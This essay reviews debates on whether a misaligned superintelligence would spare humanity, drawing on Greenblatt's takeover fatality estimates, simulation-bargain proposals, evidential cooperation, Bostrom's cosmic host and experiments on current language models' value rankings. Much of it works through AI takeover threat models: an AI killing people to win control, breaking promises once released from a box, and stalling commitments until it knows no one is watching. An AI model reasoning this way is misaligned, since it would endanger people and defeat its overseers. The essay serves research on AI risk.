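Factory farming is still a bad sign. Christiano says that we kill cows because it meaningfully helps us with something else, and that we wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. That is probably true, but it means that slight kindness protects animals only when we give up little by protecting them. People want cheap meat more than they want chickens to have room to move. A superintelligence that had some use for humans could treat us the same way and still be slightly kind by Christiano's measure.

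The horses are a milder case. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Some were slaughtered, but much of the decline came from people breeding fewer of them. Slight kindness wouldn't prevent this, because it covers only animals that already exist. A machine could let humanity dwindle in the same way. But most people want their descendants to go on living, and a machine that cared about what people want would have to take that into account.

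One of Christiano's readers described a similar attitude to chickens. He loathes factory farming and would spend much of his money to end it, but he wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it. Human kindness often involves caring whether creatures suffer without caring whether they continue to exist, which matters for anyone who uses it as a model for machines.

Yudkowsky mentions a worse case, the European conquest of the Americas. The people who lived there could say clearly what they wanted, and some Europeans took their side, but this didn't save them because the settlers gained more from the land than they expected to gain from trade. The Earth would matter little to a superintelligence that already owned thousands of stars, but it would be nearly everything within reach of one that had just escaped from a laboratory.

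The human record therefore supports Christiano's claim that intelligent beings can be slightly kind. It also suggests that what happens to the weak depends mainly on what they have that the strong want.

### Fish and the meaning of friendship

Soares doubts that humans are slightly kind even in Christiano's sense. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to rise above their present state and learn the meaning of friendship. He expects that we would also teach young alien civilisations friendship instead of granting their wishes. A machine might likewise turn us into something it liked better.

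Even a machine that aimed to give people what they want would have to decide what that is. If it granted wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would survive unharmed. If it met a baby, it would have to decide whether the baby wanted to grow up. Soares thinks a good outcome requires something close to what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He considers that a small target among all the things "satisfying preferences" could mean.

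Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound harder than it is. When most people try to help a creature and it clearly hates what they are doing, they try something else. A helper can find out that humans would rather not be killed without having a theory of ideal preferences. Another commenter added that a helper who was afraid of doing harm could just leave the weaker species alone.

Soares answered that the harm might come gradually. A creature with inconsistent wishes could agree to every step and still reach an outcome it would never have agreed to. He pointed out that many teenagers hold foolish philosophies and might commit themselves to one permanently if somebody gave them the power.

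The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had been able to align humans with their interests. He writes a series of fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants in different ways, and concludes that no way of serving them seems completely satisfactory from the ants' point of view. This supports Soares's view that it is hard to do right by much simpler minds. But someone devoted to ants could misunderstand them badly and still not wipe them out, so this objection matters less if slight kindness only has to keep weaker minds alive.

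Soares moved a little in this direction. He said the exchange had made him more inclined to think that an unfriendly AI would keep existing people and warp them than kill them. He allowed that the chance of this might be at least one in a thousand, and wasn't sure what he would eventually conclude.

### Would kindness survive reflection?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks a mind that starts out slightly kind might later lose any special concern for the beings that happen to exist. On reflection, it might ask why those beings should matter more than all the others it could create. He suspects he would lose that special concern himself if he thought about it for long enough.

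He compares concepts such as "agent" and "preference" to the old idea of gods. Someone from an ancient civilisation might be appalled that we do nothing for the spirits that make the crops grow. We no longer think there are such spirits, so we don't feel that we have given up any of our values. A superintelligence might find that "what humans want" doesn't refer to anything clear either.

Christiano doesn't believe that people would lose 99% of their kindness to existing beings if they had more time to think. Another commenter argued that an AI with any kindness would steer its own reflection away from results it would find horrifying. But Habryka expects the results to look fine to the AI and horrifying to us, because the AI would judge them by its own idea of kindness. The commenter's argument doesn't address this. Nobody has watched a mind reflect for the equivalent of a million years,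 so both men are largely guessing. Habryka's objection is therefore a better reason to be unsure than to expect the worst.

An AI that was slightly kind might also have less welcome preferences. A commenter asked why, if an AI could end up with a trillionth of its motives devoted to kindness, it couldn't have another trillionth devoted to watching its enemies suffer or exercising power over others. For selfish reasons, he thought he might prefer an AI that killed everyone to one with such motives.

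Christiano answered that an AI has little to gain from spite during training, whereas evolution gave humans more reason to be spiteful. He also said that his 50% already includes AIs whose preferences about humans are incompatible with our survival. The commenter suggested that spite could still develop if developers trained AIs to compete with each other or tried to teach them a sense of justice. Christiano is probably right that spite is less likely than kindness, since developers are at least trying to make their systems seem kind. But his argument depends on kindness taking very few resources, and a machine that can look after humanity with a trillionth of its resources can torment it with about the same amount.

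### What sunlight costs

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) estimates what a superintelligence would give up by leaving the Earth alone. He was answering people who say that a superintelligence won't bother with the Earth because the solar system is so large. If it encloses the Sun in collectors, it has to leave a gap for the Earth to get any ordinary sunlight.

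Imagine a sphere centred on the Sun and passing through the Earth. If *d* is the distance from the Sun to the Earth, the sphere has an area of 4π*d*<sup>2</sup>. If *r* is the Earth's radius, the Earth covers a disc on that sphere with an area of π*r*<sup>2</sup>. The share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is therefore

π*r*<sup>2</sup> / 4π*d*<sup>2</sup> = *r*<sup>2</sup> / 4*d*<sup>2</sup>

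Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to spare that sunlight with asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury goods magnate, for $77 of his $170 billion.

That gap has to follow the Earth around the Sun, so each collector would have to turn edge-on when the Earth was behind it. It would be simpler to leave a gap along the Earth's whole orbit. This gap is a band 2*r* wide and 2π*d* long, with an area of 4π*rd*, and its share of the sphere is

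4π*rd* / 4π*d*<sup>2</sup> = *r* / *d*

This comes to about 4.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, roughly 100,000 times as much. Arnault would now have to give up more than $7 million.

It would take much less energy to keep people alive without also preserving the Earth. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts.

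| What the machine leaves for humans | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Enough energy to run eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | Less than a tenth of a cent |
| Sunlight for the Earth, through a gap that follows it | 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | $77 |
| Sunlight for the Earth, through a gap along its whole orbit | 4.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | About $7.3 million |

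The two sunlight figures are calculated as if the Sun were a point. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, so collectors close to it would need a much wider gap for light from its whole face to reach the Earth. Collectors further out could catch most of the light that missed the Earth.

Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't hand over $77 merely because he can afford it. He could spend it on an expensive biscuit, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and far more things cost $77 than he could ever pay for. This is a good answer to anyone who relies only on the size of the solar system, but not to Christiano, who thinks that the machine might have a slight wish to spare us and that this could be enough because sparing us would take so few of its resources.

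### A billionth of everything

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimates how many people would die if AIs whose aims go badly against their developers' intentions took over. He guesses that about half of the people alive would die, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He counts people as dead if the AI changes them into someone very different without their consent, which would include most of the warped humans that Soares describes. People who agree to have their minds copied into a computer don't count as dead.

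Greenblatt thinks the main downside for an AI of sparing people is delay, because it can't build its industry quite as fast if it has to keep the Earth habitable. He expects the delay to be probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. The expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach, but this takes billions of years, so he estimates that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually have.

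A commenter objected that even a billionth of the galaxies within reach could be a whole galaxy or more, and that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a slight share of your resources on it. If he valued peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, he would buy only peaches rather than spend 1% of his fruit budget on apples. Another commenter estimated that if the matter needed to keep one person in minimal comfort were turned into the best possible computer, it could do as much computing in one second as all of today's computers could in three billion years.

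Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent will give up a small share of its resources even if it could achieve a lot with that share. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. Whether a machine would care like this depends on how its goals are structured. Greenblatt's estimate of how few resources it would take to keep us alive seems sound, but that doesn't help us if the machine's goals push it to use every resource it can get.

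Slight kindness might also save less than people hope. Greenblatt points out that a slightly kind AI might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. It might instead scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources.

### How people could die anyway

Greenblatt describes three ways AIs could cause mass death. They could kill people to take over or stay in control. Their industry could make the Earth uninhabitable afterwards. Or they could want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them.

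| Route | Greenblatt's estimate, given a takeover | Would slight kindness prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average, with a 5% chance of extinction, if industry doesn't cause extinction | Rarely |
| Industrial expansion | A 25% chance that a large share of people die, including a 15% chance of extinction | Usually |
| A wish to kill or remake people | An 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction | Rarely |

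These figures make extinction about 25% likely. In the other 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25% and brings the expected share of people who die to about half. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. Most of the numbers are plainly guesses, but they are still useful because they show where slight kindness would make a difference.

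A slight concern for weaker minds would matter most if the threat to them came from industrial expansion. Greenblatt gives about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from kindness or from bargains with other powerful beings. He gives about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves people protected in roughly 70% of cases.

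A small motive to keep humans alive could fail if the AI is impatient. Suppose that it values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait. A month's delay would then lose it almost a thousandth of the value it hopes to get, which is more than 800,000 times Greenblatt's billionth. An AI might also be racing against others. Christiano thinks this is the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover, because being a couple of days faster gains AIs as a whole almost nothing but could win one of them a much larger share. And an AI might never get round to saving anyone. People and organisations are bad at doing small, easy tasks unrelated to the rest of their work, although Greenblatt thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might be better at it.

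He later became less optimistic. In a comment on his own notes, he gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He was more hopeful that bargains would lead them to do so. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%. If he is right, AIs are more likely than not to lack even this slight concern for people, though almost any agent with some kindness would give up so small a share of its resources.

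Sparing people during the takeover itself would no longer be a tiny sacrifice for an AI. Suppose that it values winning control of everything at 1 and the survival of humanity at *k*, and that killing most people would raise its chance of winning by Δ. It would spare them only if *k* is greater than Δ. If Δ is one percentage point, *k* has to be above a hundredth, so a *k* of one trillionth is ten billion times too small. Even if Δ were only one in a million, that *k* would be a million times too small.

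Killing people doesn't always help an AI seize power, though. Greenblatt notes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI may need human allies for a while or may not want to provoke a stronger response. Several commenters answered that coup leaders spare people because they want somebody to rule, and an AI might not want that. Greenblatt also points out that if many AIs try to seize power, at least one of them is more likely to gain from something like a pandemic.

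How much an AI would gain from killing us depends heavily on how strong it is. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion. If so, a superintelligence would have little to gain from killing us, and slight kindness might be enough to stop it. A weaker system still struggling for power could gain a great deal, and people would probably have to survive that stage before a superintelligence's slight kindness could help them.

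## Could it treat weaker minds well without caring about them?

Greenblatt was more hopeful about bargains than about kindness, and a bargain could work even with an AI whose *w* is zero. The AI's gain could come from the people themselves or from somebody more powerful who cares how it treats them.

### What people could sell

A machine that does everything better than people can still gain from trading with them. Suppose that in a day it can design 1,000 circuits or mend 10,000 cables, and that a human workforce can design one circuit or mend 100 cables. To mend 100 cables, the machine gives up ten designs, while the humans give up only one. If the machine gives them five designs for every 100 cables they mend, both sides gain. Economists call this comparative advantage and usually credit it to David Ricardo, who wrote about trade between countries in 1817.

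Ricardo's reasoning takes for granted that each side keeps its own land and labour, but a superintelligence might be able to take them. Let *b* be what it gains from trading with people, *r* what it could make from the land, energy and matter they use, and *f* what it would lose by seizing them. It trades only if

*b* > *r* − *f*

An AI that still needs technicians and faces armies that could resist it might have *b* at 100, *r* at 60 and *f* at 200, so it trades. Later it builds robots that mend cables for less than it costs to feed a person, and *b* falls. It finds better uses for farmland, so *r* rises, and once no army can resist it, *f* is close to nothing. With *b* at 1, *r* at 500 and *f* at 2, it takes the land. People still have a comparative advantage, but they can earn less from it than their land is worth to the AI. The European settlers in Yudkowsky's example made much the same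 comparison.

People might offer an AI their help early in return for a promise. Suppose they have an AI locked in a box and agree to release it for half of whatever it later gains. Once it is out, it gets twice as much by keeping everything. Soares points out that the promise is worth something only if people would have refused to release an AI that was going to break it. They would have to predict its distant decisions from its code, and he thinks anyone who could do that could probably build a trustworthy AI instead. An AI might keep its word to protect its reputation, but only while it expects to meet somebody whose trust is useful.

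### A reward from a luckier humanity

People who have lost control to an AI have very little to offer it, but others might reward it for treating them well. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, imagines a civilisation like ours that builds a superintelligence on its side and comes to control a large part of the universe. It uses a small part of this to simulate many worlds that are about to build powerful AI, and watches what happens when an AI takes over one of them. If the AI leaves its humans free on Earth and binds itself never to harm them, the civilisation gives it ten real planets. If the AI harms them, the civilisation stops it, and the AI can expect at most a server to run on.

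An AI that takes over our world would have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Let *q* be the probability it gives to that. If it spares people and its world is real, it loses one planet, the Earth. If its world is a simulation, it gains ten. A machine that wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare people if

10*q* > 1 − *q*

which holds when *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

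Not every simulator would reward an AI for being kind to humans. Suppose the AI thinks there is an even chance that it is in a simulation, and a one in five chance that the simulators, if there are any, would give it ten planets for sparing people. By sparing them, it expects to gain 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1 planet and lose half a planet, so it still does so.

Delay is a bigger problem. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach. If sparing people set the AI back by a year, it would expect to lose one and a half galaxies, and with the same beliefs it would want a reward of more than fifteen galaxies. Matolcsi thinks people could give rewards this large, because three galaxies are about a five-billionth of what is reachable.

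An AI that only wants to survive is much easier to satisfy. Matolcsi would offer it the following chances of survival. The last column assumes that *q* is 50% and that the AI survives in the real world whatever it does.

| What the AI does | Its chance of survival in a simulation | Its overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| Harms people needlessly | At most 25% | At most 62.5% |
| Leaves people free on Earth | 50% | 75% |
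| Hands power to a successor that serves people and protects the old AI | 100% | 100% |

This AI does better by sparing people as long as *q* isn't zero, however small it is. Like slight kindness, the offer does little for people who are in the way during the takeover, even though Matolcsi would reduce the reward for each death.

### Can the winners afford it?

Soares had rejected earlier versions of the idea. He argued that people today couldn't build a simulation good enough to fool a superintelligence. Matolcsi accepts this, but his simulators would have a large part of the universe to work with. Soares also saw no particular reason why simulators would reward an AI for being nice to humans rather than for something else. Matolcsi answers that the descendants of people who lived through this period are among the most likely to simulate it. That seems fair, though he admits an AI might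 think of so many possible simulators that it gives up guessing what they want.

In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares and Habryka said that the simulations do no real work and that the proposal is a trade between possible worlds. Let *p* be the chance that humans keep control, *c* what the AI gives up by sparing them when it wins, and *n* what humans pay when they win. An AI with a resource-hungry goal gains from the arrangement only if *pn* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, so humans have to pay at least

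*n* = *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If *p* is 10%, the winners must give up nine planets for one to be spared. If *p* is 1%, they must give up 99. Running a million simulations changes how they hand over the planets but not the total. Matolcsi would still run them, because an AI that isn't used to trading with possible worlds might be more impressed by the thought that most minds in its position are simulated. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, objected that the AI, after winning, could likewise fill its own universe with simulations that reward ignoring humans. Matolcsi replied that it would have to reward the AIs in those simulations too, and that some people would give far more for the Earth than it would.

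The biggest disagreement was about *p*. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, chance events split the world into branches, and the winners would have to be in branches other than ours. Soares thinks that being 20% confident of success doesn't mean that 20% of the branches succeed, because the outcome may be almost settled already without anyone knowing which way. He suggests that success could require the equivalent of 75 coin tosses all coming up heads. Then *p* would be 2<sup>−75</sup>, and the winners would have to give up about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> stars to have a single star spared, which is more than the 10<sup>22</sup> stars in a hundred billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each.

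Greenblatt answered that *p* can't be that low if Soares believes his own work matters. Suppose the world would be one ten-billionth more likely to lose control if Soares had never existed. A quantum event several decades ago could have decided whether he was born, or whether someone equally useful was. So a few quantum events must be able to change the odds by about one in ten billion, which is far more than 2<sup>−75</sup>.

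If the odds of winning are one in ten billion, the winners must give up ten billion stars, about a tenth of a galaxy, for each star spared. If sparing people means a year's delay, that loses a five-billionth of the reachable universe, and the winners would have to give up ten billion times as much, which is twice what they would own. Matolcsi agreed that odds this low would make it hard to compensate for the delay. Soares thought that 75 lucky events would very likely be enough if they began fifty years ago, because many of the people alive now would be different. But those people would have little connection with us and would have a great many other doomed worlds to rescue.

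The winners would also have to want to make the trade. Matolcsi worries that after a million safe years he would no longer think one doomed Earth was worth ten good planets, so he wants to commit himself now. The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that this is like a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thinks that an adult who had solemnly promised a hundred-millionth of his money would usually keep the promise. He may be right about many people, and only a few of the winners would need to be like that.

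Finally, Soares questioned who would do the buying. Other AIs might bid for the same favours, offering two planets of paperclips for one planet of staples. If anyone did pay for humans, he thought it would more likely be aliens in our own universe, buying copies of human brains from an AI that had killed us and treated us as stock to sell.

### Waiting to find out

An AI that isn't sure whether its world is real could leave people alone for now, make itself cleverer, and kill them once it was sure nobody was watching. Matolcsi's offer is meant to prevent this. The simulated AI gets its planets only if it binds itself before it becomes clever enough to expect to find out whether its world is real, and if it starts testing its world first, the simulators stop it. Waiting therefore risks ten possible planets to avoid giving up one, and an AI that believed in the offer would still bind itself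 if *q* was above 9%.

But the AI would find it hard to bind itself. Matolcsi notes that it would basically have to solve the alignment problem to make sure all its later versions kept the rule, and he would let it take as long as it needed. But an AI that could solve that problem might already be clever enough to see through the simulation. The simulators would also have to tell whether an AI was honestly working on the problem or stalling. The bargain therefore depends on a period when the AI can bind itself but can't yet tell whether it is in a simulation, and nobody knows whether there would be one.

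### Choices as evidence

A superintelligence might also help strangers it will never meet, because its own choice is evidence of what they will choose. Suppose two copies of a program run in separate rooms, and each can give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. Whatever the other does, each is 1 point better off refusing. But because they are copies, they will make the same choice. Each gains 2 points overall if both give, compared with nothing if both refuse.

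A program should refuse under causal decision theory, since its choice can't affect what happens in the other room, but it should pay under evidential decision theory, because its choice is evidence about what the other will do. According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, functional decision theory and some related ideas can lead to the same kind of cooperation.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applies this to a universe, or a set of universes, large enough to contain many agents who reason as we do. If we take their values into account, they are more likely to take ours into account, without anyone having to send a message, run a simulation or make a promise. He argues that to get all the benefits, everyone should promote the same weighted sum of everyone's goals.

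This could protect weak minds indirectly. A paperclip maker might think that some distant civilisations would hate for anyone to wipe out a younger species, and that some of those civilisations reason much as it does. Sparing people would then give it evidence that those civilisations were making a few paperclips. In the exchange with Matolcsi, Greenblatt guessed that evolved beings control about half of all resources and would often give up a moderate amount to rescue others like them.

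The benefit shrinks quickly as the similarity gets weaker. Suppose that helping costs an agent *C* and that it gains *B* if its partner helps too. Let *d* be how much likelier the partner is to help if the agent does. For identical programs *d* is 1, and for agents with nothing in common it is 0. Helping pays if

*dB* > *C*

If *d* is 1, the agent only has to gain more from the partner's help than it loses by giving its own. If *d* is a tenth, it has to gain more than ten times what it loses, and if *d* is a thousandth, more than a thousand times.

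Having a huge number of partners may not make up for this. Suppose a million agents have different goals, and each divides its help equally among the others. If one agent's choice raises the chance that each of the others will help by 0.1 percentage points, it can expect about a thousand extra helpers. But each gives it only about a millionth of their help, so the agent gains about a thousandth of one agent's help. It could expect the same gain from a single partner who gave it all their help. Large worlds help mainly by making it more likely that somebody can easily supply what the agent wants.

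DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, gives a reason to think that *d* is small where it matters most. On his model of decision-making, agents are probably much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. A paperclip maker's choice would then be strong evidence about other paperclip makers, who would have made paperclips anyway, and weak evidence about the civilisations that care about humans. He thinks his doubts apply at least to humans and early AIs, and probably to advanced superintelligences too. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, does not currently treat evidential cooperation as a research priority, according to its *Overview*.

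Humans would be poor partners in this kind of cooperation, because our reasoning may not be much like a superintelligence's and we have little to offer it. We would benefit only if stronger partners happened to want us alive.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom's cosmic host could include simulators as well as distant civilisations. Bostrom thinks it probably exists, because there are several ways it could. If we live in a simulation, at least one simulator exists. If the universe is infinite or just very large, it probably contains very advanced civilisations. Some theories in physics imply a vast number of other universes. A god would also count as a host. So would superintelligences that humans build later, although the host's existence would then depend on us.

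He is more careful about the many-worlds interpretation. It would imply that advanced civilisations exist in other branches, but those branches might have so little weight that they should hardly affect our decisions.

Most members of the host couldn't reach us. Bostrom suggests they could still influence us by predicting what we do and acting accordingly in places they control. If a superintelligence here cares about what happens in those places, it has a reason to behave as they would like.

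Advanced civilisations might have common norms because they tend to end up with similar values, or because they model each other and settle on rules that each expects the others to follow. Bostrom allows that nearly all alignment failures, in every civilisation, might produce AIs that are wrong in the same direction. A superintelligence would be better than we are at working out what the norms were. If the reasons for obeying them were prudential, it would do so whatever it cared about, but if the reasons were moral, its obedience would depend on whether it had moral motives.

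Bostrom thinks the host may care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about its goals, and that cooperativeness depends partly on how resource-satiable those goals are. The machine that needs about fourteen galaxies shows why. Suppose the norms allow it twenty, and breaking them would give it an even chance of getting a billion galaxies or none. On the scale used earlier, twenty galaxies and a billion are both worth almost 1 to it, so breaking the norms would mean giving up near-certain success for a 50% chance of it. A machine that valued every additional galaxy equally would break them, because it would get 500 million galaxies on average.

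An exception would arise if most of the host were AIs that came from alignment failures and shared one resource-hungry goal. They might welcome another AI with the same goal, because every galaxy it took would serve that goal too.

### Five assumptions

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, the LessWrong critique of Bostrom, arranges his assumptions as a ladder in which each rung depends on the ones below it:

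1. Rationality, in some form, is a useful guide to how superintelligences and aliens behave.
2. Some of these civilisations can coordinate on a very large scale, including with others they can't contact.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos.
4. Some of those preferences bind us morally, or give us prudential reasons to comply.
5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

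The argument that a host exists succeeds if any one of its grounds holds. If there were three independent grounds, each with a 50% chance of holding, the chance that at least one held would be 87.5%. The ladder fails if any of its five rungs fails, so if each had an 80% chance of holding given the ones below, the chance that all five held would be only about 33%. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could believe in the host and still doubt that it gives a superintelligence much reason to do anything.

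The second rung looks weakest. Messages between galaxies take millions of years, so members of the host could hardly bargain, and none could check what another was doing deep inside its territory. Coordinating without contact avoids these problems, but it depends on members reasoning similarly, which DiGiovanni doubts, and aliens may think very differently from each other.

The fifth is nearly as weak. A superintelligence can't find out who lives beyond its horizon just by thinking harder. It might need astronomical evidence that it could never collect. It would also have to guess what unknown beings wanted, knowing only that they were powerful.

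The third is also uncertain. Some civilisations might not care what happens elsewhere, and others might hide for fear of being attacked. Some might even shut down for billions of years until the universe cools, because computing takes less energy at lower temperatures.

The fourth rung is easier for a prudent AI to defend than for a moral philosopher, because the AI needs only some chance of reward or punishment. But according to the critique, a rule that holds only because a stronger party can impose it very easily is domination rather than a norm, and the weak can't count on it if the stronger party changes its mind.

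### Whose rules?

Even if cosmic norms exist, they might not protect humans. Bostrom says they might reflect the preferences of those with the most resources or power, and he lists several ways of weighting votes. Humanity would count as much as any other civilisation if each had one vote, but if each joule of free energy had one vote, a civilisation using the output of a single star like the Sun would have about 500 trillion times as many votes as humanity would get for the energy used by the bodies of everyone alive.

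Much of the host might consist of AIs that killed their own makers, and they would have no obvious interest in a rule against doing so. Bostrom also imagines a superintelligence so fully aligned with the host that it would shut itself down if it thought the host preferred that. It would presumably also remove people if the host wanted that.

The best reason to hope for a rule that protects the weak is that most of the powerful are weaker than someone else. Suppose that ten civilisations differ in strength and none knows its own rank. Under a rule that the strong must spare the weak, each would lose 1 point for every weaker civilisation and gain 100 points if a stronger one exists. On average, each would lose 4.5 points and gain 90, so all ten would support the rule. Once they learn their ranks, the strongest would lose 9 points under the rule and gain nothing. The other nine would still want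 it, but they may be unable to enforce it against the strongest.

Bostrom similarly warns that some of humanity's prudential reasons to follow moral norms may depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a later and better informed humanity might no longer have. He compares this to choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance". People who don't yet know whether they will be rich or poor have a selfish reason to want decent treatment for the poor, but the rich may lose that reason once they know. His warning seems to apply even more strongly to a superintelligence, which could probably learn much more about its own position than we can. An AI that spared people only out of prudence would have no reason left to do so if it became confident that nobody stronger was watching and that nobody elsewhere would reciprocate.

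## What do present AI systems show about how they value other minds?

Nobody can test a superintelligence, but researchers have asked present language models to choose between human lives and other things, and have counted more than a million answers. These answers show fairly well what a model will pick in a particular setting. They show much less about *w*, the weight that a system gives to the welfare of others, because a model can give a kind answer for reasons unrelated to anyone's welfare.

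### Constitutions written by models

In March 2026, the LessWrong critique of Bostrom's cosmic host previewed an experiment on whether language models would put the host's wishes ahead of human welfare. The companion post *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* gives the full results. ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, and ASI for artificial superintelligence.

A constitution here is a document that sets out how an AI system should behave and what it should care about. The experiment started from 37 clauses modelled on an early Anthropic constitution. Six AI delegates, each with a different moral philosophy, each proposed an amendment to every clause, for a total of 222. A further step merged these into a constitution for a superintelligence, once with 90% credence in the cosmic host and once with 10%.

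Various models were then tested on 30 moral scenarios, with or without one of these constitutions in the prompt. Each scenario had one answer that prioritised human welfare, one that prioritised reducing suffering, and one that followed the cosmic host. Without a constitution, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 leaned strongly towards human welfare and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 towards reducing suffering. Google's Gemini models were the easiest of the leading commercial models to steer. Gemini 3 Pro followed the host in 18% of its answers without a constitution, 35% with the 90% version and about 3% with the 10% version. The rise from 18% to 35% amounts to only about five of the 30 scenarios.

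Three Claude models reacted differently to the same 90% constitution. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of answer gained or lost:

| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Most tests ran only three times, so a shift of three points, or about one scenario, could easily be chance. The larger shifts are less likely to be chance, but they don't last from one version to the next. When Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro in March, the new model leaned more towards human welfare and gained 12 points on the cosmic host instead of 17. If a model's leanings can change this much in an ordinary update, they are a poor basis for predicting what a superintelligence would want.

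The post also tests whether Gemini was responding to the argument or only to the mention of aliens. A third constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only the advice to choose as if setting a policy for many similar agents. Gemini 3 Pro moved 25 points towards the host with this version, more than with the 90% version, which suggests the reasoning had some effect. But the third constitution also left out a rule that preventing severe suffering comes first, and that omission could explain the difference.

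The rule mattered in a scenario called the Empathy Engine, in which trillions of simulated beings suffer intensely while the engine runs. With no constitution, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic answer. With the 90% constitution, all three switched to preventing the suffering, although that constitution was supposed to make them more likely to choose the cosmic answer. A better test of whether Gemini follows the argument would be to give it a constitution of the same length with the reasoning scrambled. The post proposes this test but doesn't report running it.

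The models could also follow an argument without acting on it. They answered a set of questions about decision theory as well. With the 90% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's answers moved 29 points towards evidential decision theory, under which copies of a program in separate rooms should help each other. Opus 4.5's answers moved 12 points the same way, but it gained only four points on the cosmic host. A superintelligence might likewise understand every argument for respecting distant civilisations and still give them little weight.

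The experiment is circular, as the post acknowledges, because models wrote both the constitutions and the scenarios, which drew on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. The results therefore partly reflect how language models respond to each other's fiction. Models can also misread these texts. In a panel discussion under the 10% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro claimed that the text gave the host 90% credence, and in one of two runs it accused the other models of hallucinating when they quoted the real figure. A bug may have caused this, and the behaviour later stopped.

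A system that follows a constitution in its prompt may only be doing as it was told, whereas a superintelligence would form its own view about whether a cosmic host exists. The answers without a constitution are more useful, because they reflect how each developer trained its models. They suggest that developers can influence whose good a system puts first, and that two well-meaning developers can get different results. A system that cares most about people and one that cares most about suffering would often agree today, but they might disagree about whether to keep a world with people in it.

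### How many lives one life is worth

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to measure such priorities. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order, since a model might favour whichever outcome comes first.

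From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more a model prefers it. Choices vary a little from one try to the next, so each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*<sub>x</sub> and a spread *σ*<sub>x</sub>. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>))

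where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are equal, the chance is 50%. If they differ by as much as the combined spread, it is 84%.

A model that answered at random would fit this formula badly, and its preferences would often be circular, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a kettle and a kettle to a parrot. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models fitted better and that the largest had circular preferences less than 1% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the activity inside the networks, which suggests that the rankings don't just result from how the questions were worded.

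Larger models also agreed more with each other, probably because they all learned from much the same human writing. The paper favours this explanation too. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that intelligent minds in general converge on the same values, since an alien superintelligence wouldn't have read that writing. Reassuringly, the larger models were more strongly opposed to outcomes that gave an AI power through force.

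The findings about whose lives count were less reassuring. To compare lives in different countries, the paper fits a curve for each one:

U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

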